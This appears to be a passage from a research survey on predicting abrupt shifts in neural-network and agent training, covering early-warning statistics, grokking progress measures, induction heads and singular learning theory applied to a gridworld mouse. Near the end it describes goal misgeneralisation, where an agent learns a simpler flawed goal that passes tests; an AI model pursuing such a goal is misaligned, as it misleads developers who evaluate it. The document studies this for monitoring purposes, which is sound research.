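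Ditlevsen and Johnsen applied these ideas to abrupt warmings in Greenland during the last ice age. They found no significant rise in variance and autocorrelation before any of them, and the waits between warmings fitted the exponential distribution that a constant hazard rate produces. They concluded that noise had caused the warmings and that hopes of early detection might be "wishful thinking".

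Boers (2018), in *Early-warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events in a high-resolution ice core record*, used a finer version of the same record, with a value for every five years, and reached a different conclusion. Boers kept only the fluctuations shorter than about a century. Variance rose significantly before 12 of 17 events, and both variance and autocorrelation rose before 6, when chance alone would rarely produce more than 5. A dust record from the same ice showed both signals before only one event. So the lack of a warning in one measurement is weak evidence that a jump was random. When monitoring an agent, heavy smoothing of the reward curve could easily remove the fluctuations that would give a warning.

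### Drift too fast to follow

A system can also fail to follow a stable state that never disappears or becomes less stable. Ashwin and colleagues illustrate this with a state that moves at a steady speed r and pulls the system toward it at rate k. The system settles a distance r/k behind the state. If the pull works only within a distance R, the system can no longer follow once r/k exceeds R, so the critical speed is kR.

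Suppose an agent closes 1% of the gap between its skill and the difficulty of its tasks at each update, and learns nothing from tasks more than two levels above its skill. If a curriculum raises the difficulty by one level every 60 updates, the agent stays 1.7 levels behind and keeps learning. If the difficulty rises by one level every 40 updates, the lag grows toward 2.5 levels, and the agent stops learning when it passes two. The lag is the quantity to measure here, because the agent's recovery rate is 1% per update throughout and so the fluctuations don't change.

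Real systems usually tip at lower speeds because the pull weakens with distance. In one of Ashwin and colleagues' examples, taking R as the distance to the tipping point gives a critical speed four times too high. The threshold can also be very sharp. In their model of global temperature, the climate recovered when its parameters changed at a rate of 0.18 per year, but it tipped when the same change happened at 0.19 per year.

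Critical slowing down may still give a warning if the rate at which conditions change rises gradually. The system then lags further and further behind its moving equilibrium, and in some cases it recovers more slowly from disturbances around that lagging position before it stops tracking the equilibrium. A sudden increase in the rate gives no such warning.

### Finding the cause in a training run

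In training, the drift can come from opponents that keep improving, a curriculum, or a scheduled cut in the learning rate or exploration bonus. The noise comes from the random choice of training examples and chance in individual games. Developers have an advantage over climate scientists because they know their own schedules in advance, but they don't know how the opponents in self-play will change.

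Some schedules can produce a false warning. With plain gradient steps near a stable state, k is proportional to the learning rate, and the noise σ² is proportional to the squared learning rate divided by the batch size. The variance σ²/(2k) is therefore proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

| What happens | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| The stable state weakens and k falls from 1 to 0.1 | rises from 0.37 to 0.90 | ten times as large |
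| The developer cuts the learning rate to a tenth | rises from 0.37 to 0.90 | a tenth as large |
| The developer cuts the batch size to a tenth | stays at 0.37 | ten times as large |

This supports Ditlevsen and Johnsen's rule that autocorrelation and variance must rise together to count as a sign that a state is disappearing. It is still safer to measure them with the learning rate and batch size fixed, which developers can do on a saved copy of the agent. They can also disturb the copy's weights slightly, continue training, and time how long its behaviour takes to return to normal. This measures k directly, which is rarely practical in a lake or an ocean.

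Saved copies also make it possible to find the cause of a shift by replaying the training that led up to it.

| Cause | Replay with new random seeds | Replay with conditions frozen | Replay with the drift at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow passage by a saddle | similar timing, possibly a different outcome | still shifts | little change |
| A stable state disappears | similar timing | no shift if frozen early enough | shift at about the same point of the schedule |
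| Random jump | widely scattered timing | still shifts eventually | timing stays scattered |
| Drift too fast to follow | similar timing | no shift | shift may not happen at all |

Freezing works best for schedules, because freezing the opponent in self-play also stops half of the learning. If the shift then fails to appear, it could have depended on either the changes in the opponent or the learning that stopped. These replays come too late to predict the shift they explain, but they show which signals would be worth monitoring in the next run.

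We can infer much less about a shift's cause from how sudden it is. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) studied training runs that broke down. The agreement between gradients from different batches collapsed sharply, and the paper infers from this that the training process had changed its structure rather than slowly accumulated noise. But random jumps, like those of the stag hunters, are also sudden.

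### Flickering between strategies

If noise is strong enough, a system may flicker, or jump back and forth between two stable states before it settles in the new one. A flickering agent would mostly use a new strategy for a stretch of training, then return to the old one. An agent that tries the new strategy at random in 1% of its games isn't flickering, because its policy stays the same.

Unlike most warning signals, flickering can show what the new behaviour will be. A histogram of some measure of behaviour would have two peaks, one for each strategy. But flickering requires a low barrier in both directions, so it will not precede a shift to a strategy that is much harder to leave than the old one. Ten stag hunters, for example, leave hare so much more slowly than stag that once they switch to hare, they effectively stay there.

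Flickering also doesn't always produce the same statistics as critical slowing down. *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition* examined a lake that turned eutrophic (overloaded with nutrients). Variance rose for 10 to 30 years before the shift but autocorrelation fell, so a monitor that required both to rise would have given no warning.

Variance alone is no better, since it rises whenever the noise does. In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) trained neural networks on 4,000 simulated series, half of which flickered. They tested the networks on six other simulated systems, where the series without flickering had a temporary increase in noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random series with flickering above a random one without it. Variance scored 0.5 in most of the systems, the same as guessing,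 while the networks scored much higher. On real data, the networks detected flickering in two body-temperature records from dormice about to hibernate and in a climate record from Ethiopia. They missed it in two other dormouse records, where the fluctuations were less pronounced.

### A test on thousands of pictures

Most tests of warning signals on real data involve only a few shifts. Reddit's r/place is a useful exception, an online game in which users share a canvas and each can usually recolour one pixel every five minutes. In 2022, 10.4 million people took part over three and a half days. Communities drew thousands of pictures and defended them against others who wanted the space, so a picture could stay the same for hours before attackers quickly replaced it.

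Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2025), in *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, tried to predict these attacks. They counted a shift when more than 35% of a picture's pixels differed from the colour each had held longest over the previous three hours, and this share was at least six times its recent average. They trained decision trees to predict the time until the next shift from 24 measurements, such as the number of active users and how quickly attacked pixels returned to their old colour. Most of the measurements included seven hours of history.

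On pictures that Falmagne and colleagues had kept out of training, the system caught half of the shifts due within 20 minutes, with false alarms at 3.6% of the other moments. Its AUC was 0.835 for a horizon of 20 minutes and 0.698 for six hours. The best standard signal, the trend in variance, did far worse. The system's performance fell only slightly when they trained it on the 2022 game and tested it on the 2023 one.

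The AUC varied widely between shifts, which the averages don't show. At the 20-minute horizon, it was above 0.8 for 44% of the shifts but no better than chance for 27%. At one hour, these figures were 27% and 41%. Some attacks may have had no detectable build-up, although better measurements might have revealed one.

The patterns before shifts also varied. Recovery often slowed strongly just before a shift, but the system also detected a milder *speeding up* somewhat earlier, when defenders restored pixels unusually fast. Falmagne and colleagues built a small model in which both can happen. In the model, recovery slows before a shift if weakening defenders make the picture less stable, but speeds up if the shift is caused by attacks that increase too quickly. A monitor that checks only for slower recovery could therefore misclassify an approaching fast-drift shift as growing stability.

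Their definition of a shift required a stable period beforehand, so early versions of the system used stability itself as a warning. They corrected this mistake by comparing only moments that followed a stable period. A detector for training runs needs the same correction, because an abrupt shift, by definition, follows a plateau. The detector should have to distinguish plateaus that are about to end from those that are not.

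### Detectors trained on simulations

Few other systems provide thousands of real shifts to learn from, so most learned detectors train on simulated ones. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent example, TipPFN. This transformer was trained on about 3.7 million simulated tasks in which conditions may drift towards a critical point, where a stable state disappears. Given a short series of measurements, it estimates how far the system is from that point. It can also use example episodes from the same system, labelled with their distance from the critical point.

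The table compares its AUC with that of the trend in variance, averaged over several lead times. The Atlantic rows come from simplified models of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation.

| System | Cause of the shift | Variance | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvested population | stable state disappears | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Atlantic circulation | stable state disappears | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
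| Atlantic circulation | drift too fast | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Decomposing soil | drift too fast | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Epileptic seizures, real recordings | unknown | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

In the two disappearing-state rows, variance already does very well and TipPFN adds little. On the fast-drift version of the Atlantic model, both methods score well below 0.5 without examples, so they usually rank the runs that are about to tip as safer than the others. Two examples raise TipPFN's score there to 0.91, but on the soil model examples lower its score. No method that Sevinchan and colleagues tested could tell recordings made before seizures from ordinary ones.

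They also point out that TipPFN's inputs in the simulations included extra variables with information about the drift, which variance could not use. This accounts for part of TipPFN's advantage. The objection is weaker in training, where developers can give a detector the learning rate, the curriculum and the opponents' results.

The main difficulty is still moving a detector to a new kind of system. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) reports that deep-learning detectors can give earlier warnings than critical slowing down but are prone to false alarms outside their training data. It recommends including a representative set of cases without a shift. *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions* (2025) found that a detector trained on one system might work well on a second, even when a detector trained on the second did not work well on the first. It suggests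 training on systems whose warnings are weak or brief, so that the detector learns to pick up faint signals.

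## What changes inside a network while performance is flat?

The warning signals discussed so far come from a system's behavior. A forecaster can also look inside a neural network, because the training program can save every weight at every step. In several small tasks, researchers have found quantities inside the network that change steadily while performance stays flat. Most of these researchers chose the quantities after seeing how the run ended, so it is much less clear that anyone could have used them as warnings.

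### What a stuck transformer does

In the main task of Gopalani and Hu, a small transformer reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16. Its first output should copy the first number. Each later output should be the sum of the input at the same position and the one before it, minus 17 if the sum is 17 or more. An input that starts 3, 5, 9, 2 should give an output that starts 3, 8, 14, 11.

During the plateau, the network gets the first output right, which takes only copying, but gets most of the others wrong. Within about 50 training steps, 80% of its neighbouring outputs are equal, compared with about 6% in correct answers. Inside the network, the vectors that represent different positions become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. The later layers then receive nearly the same information at every position, so they can hardly produce different outputs.

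Neither the repetition nor the similarity is high at the start, so training creates them. Both begin to fall during the plateau, as attention shifts towards the right inputs. Gopalani and Hu intervened on the attention to test whether its slow shift was delaying progress.

| Change to the training | Effect |
|---|---|
| Multiply attention to the right inputs by 10 from the start | shorter plateau, similarity peaks at about 0.6 |
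| Multiply it by 0.5 or 0.2 | much longer plateau |
| Supply the finished attention and embedding weights from the start | no clear plateau |
| Supply other finished parts of the network instead | plateau remains |

This is good evidence that learning where to look is the bottleneck. But Gopalani and Hu don't know why this learning is slow, so they can't calculate how long a plateau will last.

The same collapse occurs in real language models. In the Pythia family, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, similarity rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, similarity was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 by step 600. These checks cover only the start of pretraining, so they don't show whether the collapse returns before later abilities appear.

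### Grokking, taken apart

Gopalani and Hu's network saw new examples at every step, whereas in grokking a network trains on a fixed set of examples, memorises them, and learns the general rule much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*, using small transformers that learned tables of arithmetic. In one run, they trained a network on half of all divisions modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96. Accuracy on that half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half hardly improved until step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to catch up.

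By those figures, the improvement took about nine times as long as the wait before it, so the most famous example of grokking isn't an abrupt shift under the definition used here.

The wait before generalisation depended strongly on the amount of training data. On a task of combining permutations, with 25–30% of the table used for training, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore multiply the wait by five to eight. For the rule x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table.

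In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

The finished network treats numbers as angles. It turns a into the angle 2πka/113 for some whole number k, called a frequency, does the same with b, and combines the two into the angle for a + b. It then scores each possible answer c by

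cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which equals 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency is not enough, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we add their scores with equal weights, the right answer gets 5 and the best wrong one gets 2.6.

As a check, Nanda and colleagues deleted each of the five frequencies from the network's output, and the loss rose significantly every time. When they deleted everything except those five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%.

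They then applied two new measures to earlier copies of the network. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, so it shows how well the general method works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those five frequencies are removed, so it shows how well the network can do by memory.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
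|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data, and here it is also one gradient step.)

For 8,000 epochs, the network was replacing memorised answers with the general method, but its performance stayed flat because the remaining memorised part still caused wrong answers on unseen pairs. The general method needs smaller weights to do the same job, so weight decay eventually removes the memorised part, and performance jumps only after that.

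According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers who described grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit used the idea to predict two new effects and then confirmed both. In one, "ungrokking", a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising when training continues on less data.

Weight decay can't be the full explanation, though, because Power and colleagues' million-step run didn't use any. The starting weights matter too. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) studied how the loss depends on the overall size of the weights, and used what they found to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic.

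### Progress that accuracy can't show

In some tasks, accuracy stays flat because partial knowledge doesn't improve predictions. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied one such task, sparse parity, in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. The input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network isn't told which k bits matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of bits. A network that has found two of the three correct bits still does no better than guessing.

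Two observations count against the idea that the network finds the right set by chance, though the task looks solvable only that way. First, random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than at any one later moment, but in a million trials, no run finished much sooner than was typical. Second, runs that began from the same weights but saw different examples finished at similar times. In the replay test for finding the cause of a shift, widely scattered times would have pointed to a random jump.

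While performance is flat, the gradient contains a faint signal. Suppose the label is the product of two hidden bits, x₁ and x₂, and a unit switches on when most of the input bits are +1. Under a simple loss, gradient descent changes the unit's weight on bit i in proportion to the average of x₁x₂xᵢ, where inputs that leave the unit off count as zero.

1. For the hidden bit x₁, the product x₁x₂x₁ is just x₂, because x₁ times itself is 1. When the unit is on, x₂ is more often +1 than −1, so the average is clearly above zero.
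2. For any other bit, the product contains three different bits and has only a very weak connection with the unit being on.

With 51 bits, two of them hidden, the pull is 0.056 on each hidden bit and 0.0011 on any other. Single examples are so noisy that detecting the difference requires averaging over a thousand or more. With four hidden bits, the pull on each hidden bit falls to 0.0011, and detecting it takes about 2,400 times as many examples.

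Barak and colleagues also solved the equations for an idealised network. It splits the bits into k equal groups with one hidden bit in each, adds up each group using its weights, and multiplies the k sums. All weights start at 1, and the weight w of each hidden bit follows

dw/dt = wᵏ⁻¹.

For k = 3 this is dw/dt = w², the same equation as for an agent with a very low success rate, so 1/w falls in a straight line. With groups of 100 bits, w triples in the first two thirds of the training time, but accuracy rises only from 50% to about 51%. After 90% of the time, w has reached 10 and accuracy is about 66%. Barak and colleagues proved that for k of 3 or more, the fraction of the time that such a network spends with an error above 49% is at least

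1 − O((n/k)^(1 − k/2)),

where O hides a constant factor. For k = 3, the fraction is about two thirds with groups of 100 bits, as above, and about 97% with groups of 10,000.

Tracking w requires knowing which bits are hidden. In their experiments, Barak and colleagues instead plotted the furthest that any single weight had moved from its starting value, which grew gradually during the plateau. They called such a quantity a progress measure, meaning a function of the network's state that can predict the time to success.

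### Induction heads

The best-studied sudden change in language models is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a component that lets a transformer use information from earlier text. An induction head finds the previous occurrence of the current token (a word or part of one) and predicts that the token that followed it will follow again. For example, after "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once, the head raises the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, for each token, the token before it.

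*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It gauged how well each model used earlier text by measuring how much better the model predicted the 500th token than the 50th. For models with at least two layers, this advantage stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then levelled off. Induction heads formed during this rise. An advantage of 0.4 nats means giving the right token about 1.5 times as much probability.

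Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads caused the improvement by changing the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token directly, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then showed the improvement, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models showed it earlier. Deleting the heads from small models removed most of the improvement. For the largest models, the only evidence is that the heads form at the same time as the improvement occurs.

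The window is only 1–2% of a large model's training, but it lasts about as long as all the training before it, so this change also fails the one-tenth test for an abrupt shift. The heads appeared together with the ability, so they gave no lead time. Olsson and colleagues might have missed a short lead in the large models because they had only 15 saved copies of each.

Smaller experiments show more of what happens before the change. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a transformer had to pick the right label for an item from two labels shown in its input. It first learned to pick one of the two at random, ignoring the other labels in the data, and kept doing so until its induction heads formed. This is a partial solution, like copying the first number in Gopalani and Hu's task. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses only 19 numbers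 to describe a similar network. Three of them grow large and together make up the induction head. A network with just those three learns in almost the same way, if anything slightly faster.

### When the inside and the outside change separately

Researchers often call all these changes phase transitions. The term has a strict meaning in physics, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses it for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, without assuming that the two happen together or that either is sudden. In modular addition, the internal change was gradual and came first. Many induction heads can each improve gradually while their combined effect appears sharp.

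Language models also provide some evidence that internal changes can precede improvements in performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one study in which the attention patterns for recalling facts formed during a plateau in factual knowledge, before performance rose quickly. In another, attention to grammatical structure appeared before scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing this attention delayed the improvement.

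A network can also change internally with no visible effect. According to the survey, different parts of the network can take over a procedure while the procedure continues. A monitor that tracks one attention head could therefore raise a false alarm when another head takes over its function.

### Could anyone have seen it coming?

A forecaster can use a progress measure as a warning only if they can compute it before the jump. Whether they can depends on what they need to know to compute it.

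| Task | Measure | When it moved | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of neighbours | attention to the right inputs | during the plateau | which inputs each answer depends on |
| Sums of neighbours | repetition and similarity | during the plateau | none |
| Modular addition | restricted and excluded loss | during the plateau | the five frequencies of the finished network |
| Modular addition | how few frequencies the weights use | sharply at the jump | that the solution uses frequencies |
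| Modular addition | total size of the weights | during the plateau | none |
| Sparse parity | furthest movement of any weight | during the plateau | none |
| Language models | strength of induction heads | with the jump | what an induction head does |

Restricted loss has the most serious problem, because Nanda and colleagues took its five frequencies from the finished network, and another run may settle on different ones. Someone who already knew the general method would still face 3.8 million possible sets of five. Measuring how few frequencies the weights use requires knowing only the general method, but that measure rose sharply only when the jump came. Nobody could have built such a measure for box surfing in hide-and-seek before a seeker had done it.

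Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the transition will happen. A falling progress measure doesn't show how far it must fall before performance changes. A forecaster could learn the threshold from one run and fix it before testing it on the next, but that would require a new experiment. Some progress measures would probably pass this test. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* finds that nearly all the evidence for early warnings is retrospective, including the evidence for the local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex a network's solution is.

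Another problem is that researchers who study grokking pick networks that grok. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, are unusually open about this selection. They trained 1,000 networks to judge whether two numbers have the same parity. Only 177 reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs by the end of training, and 105 of those had a long plateau followed by a clear rise. If a measure also changes in the other 823 runs, it will produce mostly false alarms, but researchers who study only successful runs can't detect this.

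### Measures that don't need the answer

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures that don't depend on the particular solution a network learns. The simplest to use is the critical dimension, which measures how cleanly the network's internal representations separate inputs with different answers. To compute it, one projects the representations onto fewer, randomly chosen dimensions and finds the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time. A lower number means cleaner separation. The calculation requires the correct answers to the examples, but no theory of how the network finds them.

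Chou and colleagues tested this on modular addition, permutation composition, and sparse parity. In every case, the critical dimension fell before accuracy on unseen data began to rise. The fall before that point made up roughly 20–80% of the total when they measured it on training data, and 5–50% on unseen data. This is evidence of hidden progress, and getting it didn't require reverse-engineering the network. But a forecaster in the middle of a run doesn't know the eventual total, so the same early fall could be half of it or only a small part.

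The critical dimension can also rise before accuracy jumps. Liu and colleagues had produced grokking on pictures of handwritten digits by starting with weights more than four times the usual size and training on 1,000 of the 60,000 available pictures. Chou and colleagues found that the critical dimension rose during the plateau in this example because the representations were getting worse. Accuracy still jumped to about 80%, though a much simpler method reaches 98% on the same task. The delay disappeared with ordinary settings, so Chou and colleagues regard the example as an artefact of the training recipe. Even so, a forecaster waiting for the critical dimension to fall would have missed the jump.

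Other general measures also transfer poorly between tasks. The total size of the weights fell steadily during the plateau in modular addition. In Lin and Wang's odd-and-even task, it stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau and began to fall steadily only around when the loss on unseen pairs improved. The distance the weights had moved, which revealed progress in sparse parity, levelled off early. Even a version of restricted loss changed only about 50 epochs before the improvement, in runs with plateaus of at least 5,000 epochs.

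Lin and Wang found that a network's response to a temporary change in weight decay shifts long before the network generalises. They took saved copies of a network from all along the plateau, raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, returned it to its original value, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. They repeated this for 70 runs on three tasks, with 239,260 altered copies in all. Early in the plateau, the effects followed no clear pattern. Later, stronger weight decay consistently brought the jump forward, and weaker weight decay delayed it. In one run, this pattern appeared around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, more than 4,000 epochs before accuracy reached 95%.

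That is a long lead, but a forecaster could not use it as a warning in this form, because measuring the effect of each change means training the altered copy until it generalises. In that time, the forecaster could have trained the original network to the same point and seen the jump.

The experiment is more informative about which solution the network will reach. Lin and Wang compared each altered copy with the original network at matching accuracy by measuring the loss on unseen data along a straight line between their weights. When the change was made early in the plateau, the line often crossed a region of high loss, which suggests that the two networks had found different solutions. Later changes still affected the timing, but the rise in loss almost vanished. The solution therefore seems to be largely settled while accuracy is still at chance. However, two networks can work differently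 even if the loss doesn't rise between them. The comparison also needs two finished networks, so it can't identify the coming solution from the plateau alone.

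## Does the trade-off between reward and complexity predict the next strategy?

Researchers must work out how the finished network solves its task before they can compute a measure such as restricted loss. Singular learning theory offers a measure of complexity that they can compute without this knowledge, and a formula for when a learner should switch from a simple policy to a more complex one. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian statistics, and researchers have recently extended it to reinforcement learning. So far, the formula has been much better at explaining shifts than at predicting them.

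### Why many networks have the same policy

Suppose an agent's preference for turning left is the product ab of two weights. Then a = 1, b = 1 gives the same policy as a = 2, b = ½, or any other point on the curve ab = 1. A model with this kind of redundancy is called singular. Neural networks are singular, as Wang and Murfet (2026) explain in *Patterning*, so statistical theory that assumes a single best setting doesn't apply to them.

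The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures this freedom around a policy. Near a setting where regret is at a local minimum, some share of the settings have regret within a small tolerance ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, this share shrinks roughly like ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor.

| Regret above the minimum | Number of weights | LLC | A tolerance 100 times smaller divides the share by |
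|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 1/2 | 10 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| (ab − 1)² | 2 | 1/2 | 10 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 1/4 | 3.2 |

In the third row, moving along the curve changes nothing, so the two weights count as one. If each of d weights matters separately, the LLC is d/2. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, therefore describe 2λ as an effective number of parameters. A policy with a low LLC is simple in the sense that a large region of weight settings produces it or one almost as good, while a high LLC means that many weights must be set precisely.

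### When the complex policy takes over

An idealised Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one setting of the weights. It gives every setting a probability and revises these probabilities as it sees more episodes. After n episodes, the probability of a setting with regret G is proportional to e⁻ⁿᴳ times its starting probability. The total probability of the region around a policy with regret G₀ follows in three steps:

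1. Every setting in the region carries a factor e^(−nG₀). Settings with extra regret lose more, and those more than about 1/n above G₀ soon contribute very little.
2. The share of settings within 1/n of G₀ is about (1/n)^λ, by the definition of the LLC.
3. The region's total probability is therefore roughly e^(−nG₀) · n^(−λ).

Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula, without its smaller terms:

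F = nG₀ + λ ln n.

The learner favours the region with the lowest F. Now compare a simple policy with one that has a higher LLC by Δλ and a lower regret by ΔG. The simple policy leads at first, and the two are level at a critical number of episodes n\*, where

n\*/ln n\* = Δλ/ΔG.

| Complexity gap Δλ | Regret gap ΔG | Critical number of episodes n\* | Episodes for the complex policy to go from 10% to 90% |
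|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | about 20,000 | 490 |
| 20 | 0.005 | about 43,000 | 970 |
| 20 | 0.1 | about 1,500 | 50 |

Halving the regret gap slightly more than doubles the wait. The takeover lasts only 2–4% as long as the wait before it, so all three rows show an abrupt shift after a plateau. The shift comes at n\* because the evidence against the simple policy has by then grown large enough to outweigh its advantage in simplicity, not because the task changes.

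The neglected terms include a constant that depends on the starting probabilities. If this constant favoured the simple policy by 5 units, the switch in the first row would come about 560 episodes later, which hardly matters there but could matter a lot when n is small.

### From labelled examples to rewards

Watanabe proved the formula for supervised learning, where G is a loss and n counts independent examples. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, proved a version for agents. An agent's policy determines which episodes it sees, so episodes played by one policy are not a fair sample of another's. Elliott and colleagues correct for this by reweighting them. They estimate the regret of an agent with weights w as

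Gₙ(w) = (1/n) Σ g(τᵢ) · q(τᵢ | w)/q(τᵢ | wᵢ).

Here τᵢ is the i-th episode, wᵢ are the weights of the agent that played it, and q is the probability of the episode under the given weights. g(τᵢ) is how far the episode's return fell short of the best expected return from the same start. If the new agent is three times as likely as the old one to produce an episode, that episode counts three times. The environment's probabilities cancel out of the ratio, so it depends only on the agents' action probabilities.

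The proof relies on several assumptions:

- No possible episode may earn more than the best *expected* return from its start. This holds if the environment has no randomness and the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails in a game of chance where the best bet pays 1 half the time, because every win beats the average of 0.5.
- Around a policy that is only locally best, random variation in the estimated regret must shrink along with the regret gap. Optimal policies meet this condition automatically, but it needs checking for any other policy, including those on which an agent gets stuck.
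- The policy must be an analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it near every point. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for all negative inputs, don't meet this condition, and Elliott and colleagues used such a network in their experiment.

The theory fits self-play even less well, because an opponent that acts at random can violate the first condition, and an opponent that keeps learning changes the regret of every policy.

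### A mouse in a grid

The experiment uses a 13 by 13 grid whose outer squares are walls, which leaves 121 open squares. A mouse moves one square at a time and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, discounted by a factor γ for each extra move. In a fraction α of episodes the cheese is equally likely to be on any open square, and in the rest it is in the top left corner. There are only 14,520 possible combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate regret exactly.

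They trained a convolutional network with ordinary policy gradient. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, most runs went through three phases. The regrets in the table follow from the rules of the grid, assuming the mouse carries out each policy perfectly. The LLCs are averages over 25 runs with different seeds, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Regret | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
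| 1 | moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 0.51 | 28.4 ± 5.7 |
| 2b | heads for the corner, by way of the cheese if it is on a shortest path | 0.37 | 126.2 ± 47.0 |
| 3 | goes straight to the cheese | 0 | 328.7 ± 85.2 |

(Phase 2a, in which the mouse heads for the corner and ignores the cheese, is another policy that Elliott and colleagues looked for.)

Regret fell in steps while the LLC rose in steps, as the theory predicts. The paper calls this pattern "opposing staircases". The size of the weights grew smoothly throughout training, so the LLC wasn't simply tracking it.

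The phases also depended on α and γ. Elliott and colleagues tried four values of α from 0.4 to 0.7 and three values of γ from 0.97 to 0.99, with 14 or 15 seeds for each combination. A higher γ reduced the discount on later rewards, so the mouse lost less by taking the roundabout route of phase 1 and took longer to reach phase 2b. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6 or 0.7, every run went directly from phase 1 to phase 3. At γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, only some runs skipped phase 2b.

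If a developer had stopped the run the paper presents in detail after 2,000 gradient steps, the mouse would have headed for the corner. It would have got a perfect score if tested only with cheese in the corner, because phases 2b and 3 do equally well there. Elliott and colleagues connect this to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its designers intended. By their formula, a Bayesian learner still prefers a flawed policy to the best one if the flawed policy is simpler, with an LLC lower by more than ΔG · n/ln n, where ΔG is its regret and n is the number of episodes. After a million episodes, a policy with a regret of 0.001 would need an LLC about 72 lower than the best policy's.

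### How to measure the LLC

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a large network exactly. The usual method starts from the trained weights and lets them wander under three influences: random noise, a pull towards low regret and a pull back to the starting point. If many nearby settings work well, regret stays low as the weights wander. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average regret while wandering − regret at the start),

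where nβ is a chosen constant that sets how strongly low regret attracts the weights. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), which also uses this method, calls the measurement "extremely non-trivial". If the constants are badly chosen, the wandering network may improve on the one being measured, or become no better than a generic policy.

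Elliott and colleagues set nβ to 1,000, so an LLC of 329 means that the sampled networks had about 0.33 more regret on average than the trained one. That is nearly the full regret of phase 2b, whereas the LLC is defined in terms of parameter settings with almost no extra regret. The estimates may still rank the three phases correctly, but they are unreliable inputs for calculating n\*.

The method also takes a lot of compute. In this experiment, estimating the mouse's complexity once took about 5 GPU-hours, while a whole training run took about 3.

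### Putting the numbers into the formula

Elliott and colleagues tested whether the LLC rises at each shift, but not whether n\* correctly predicts when each shift happens. Their results are detailed enough to check this roughly.

| Switch | Complexity gap | Regret gap | n\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to phase 2b | 98 | 0.14 | 6,100 |
| Phase 2b to phase 3 | 203 | 0.37 | 4,600 |
| Phase 1 to phase 3 | 300 | 0.51 | 5,000 |

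According to these figures, phase 3 overtakes phase 1 at about 5,000 episodes, before phase 2b can, so phase 2b would never be the preferred strategy and every run should skip it. But 23 of the 25 runs went through all three phases.

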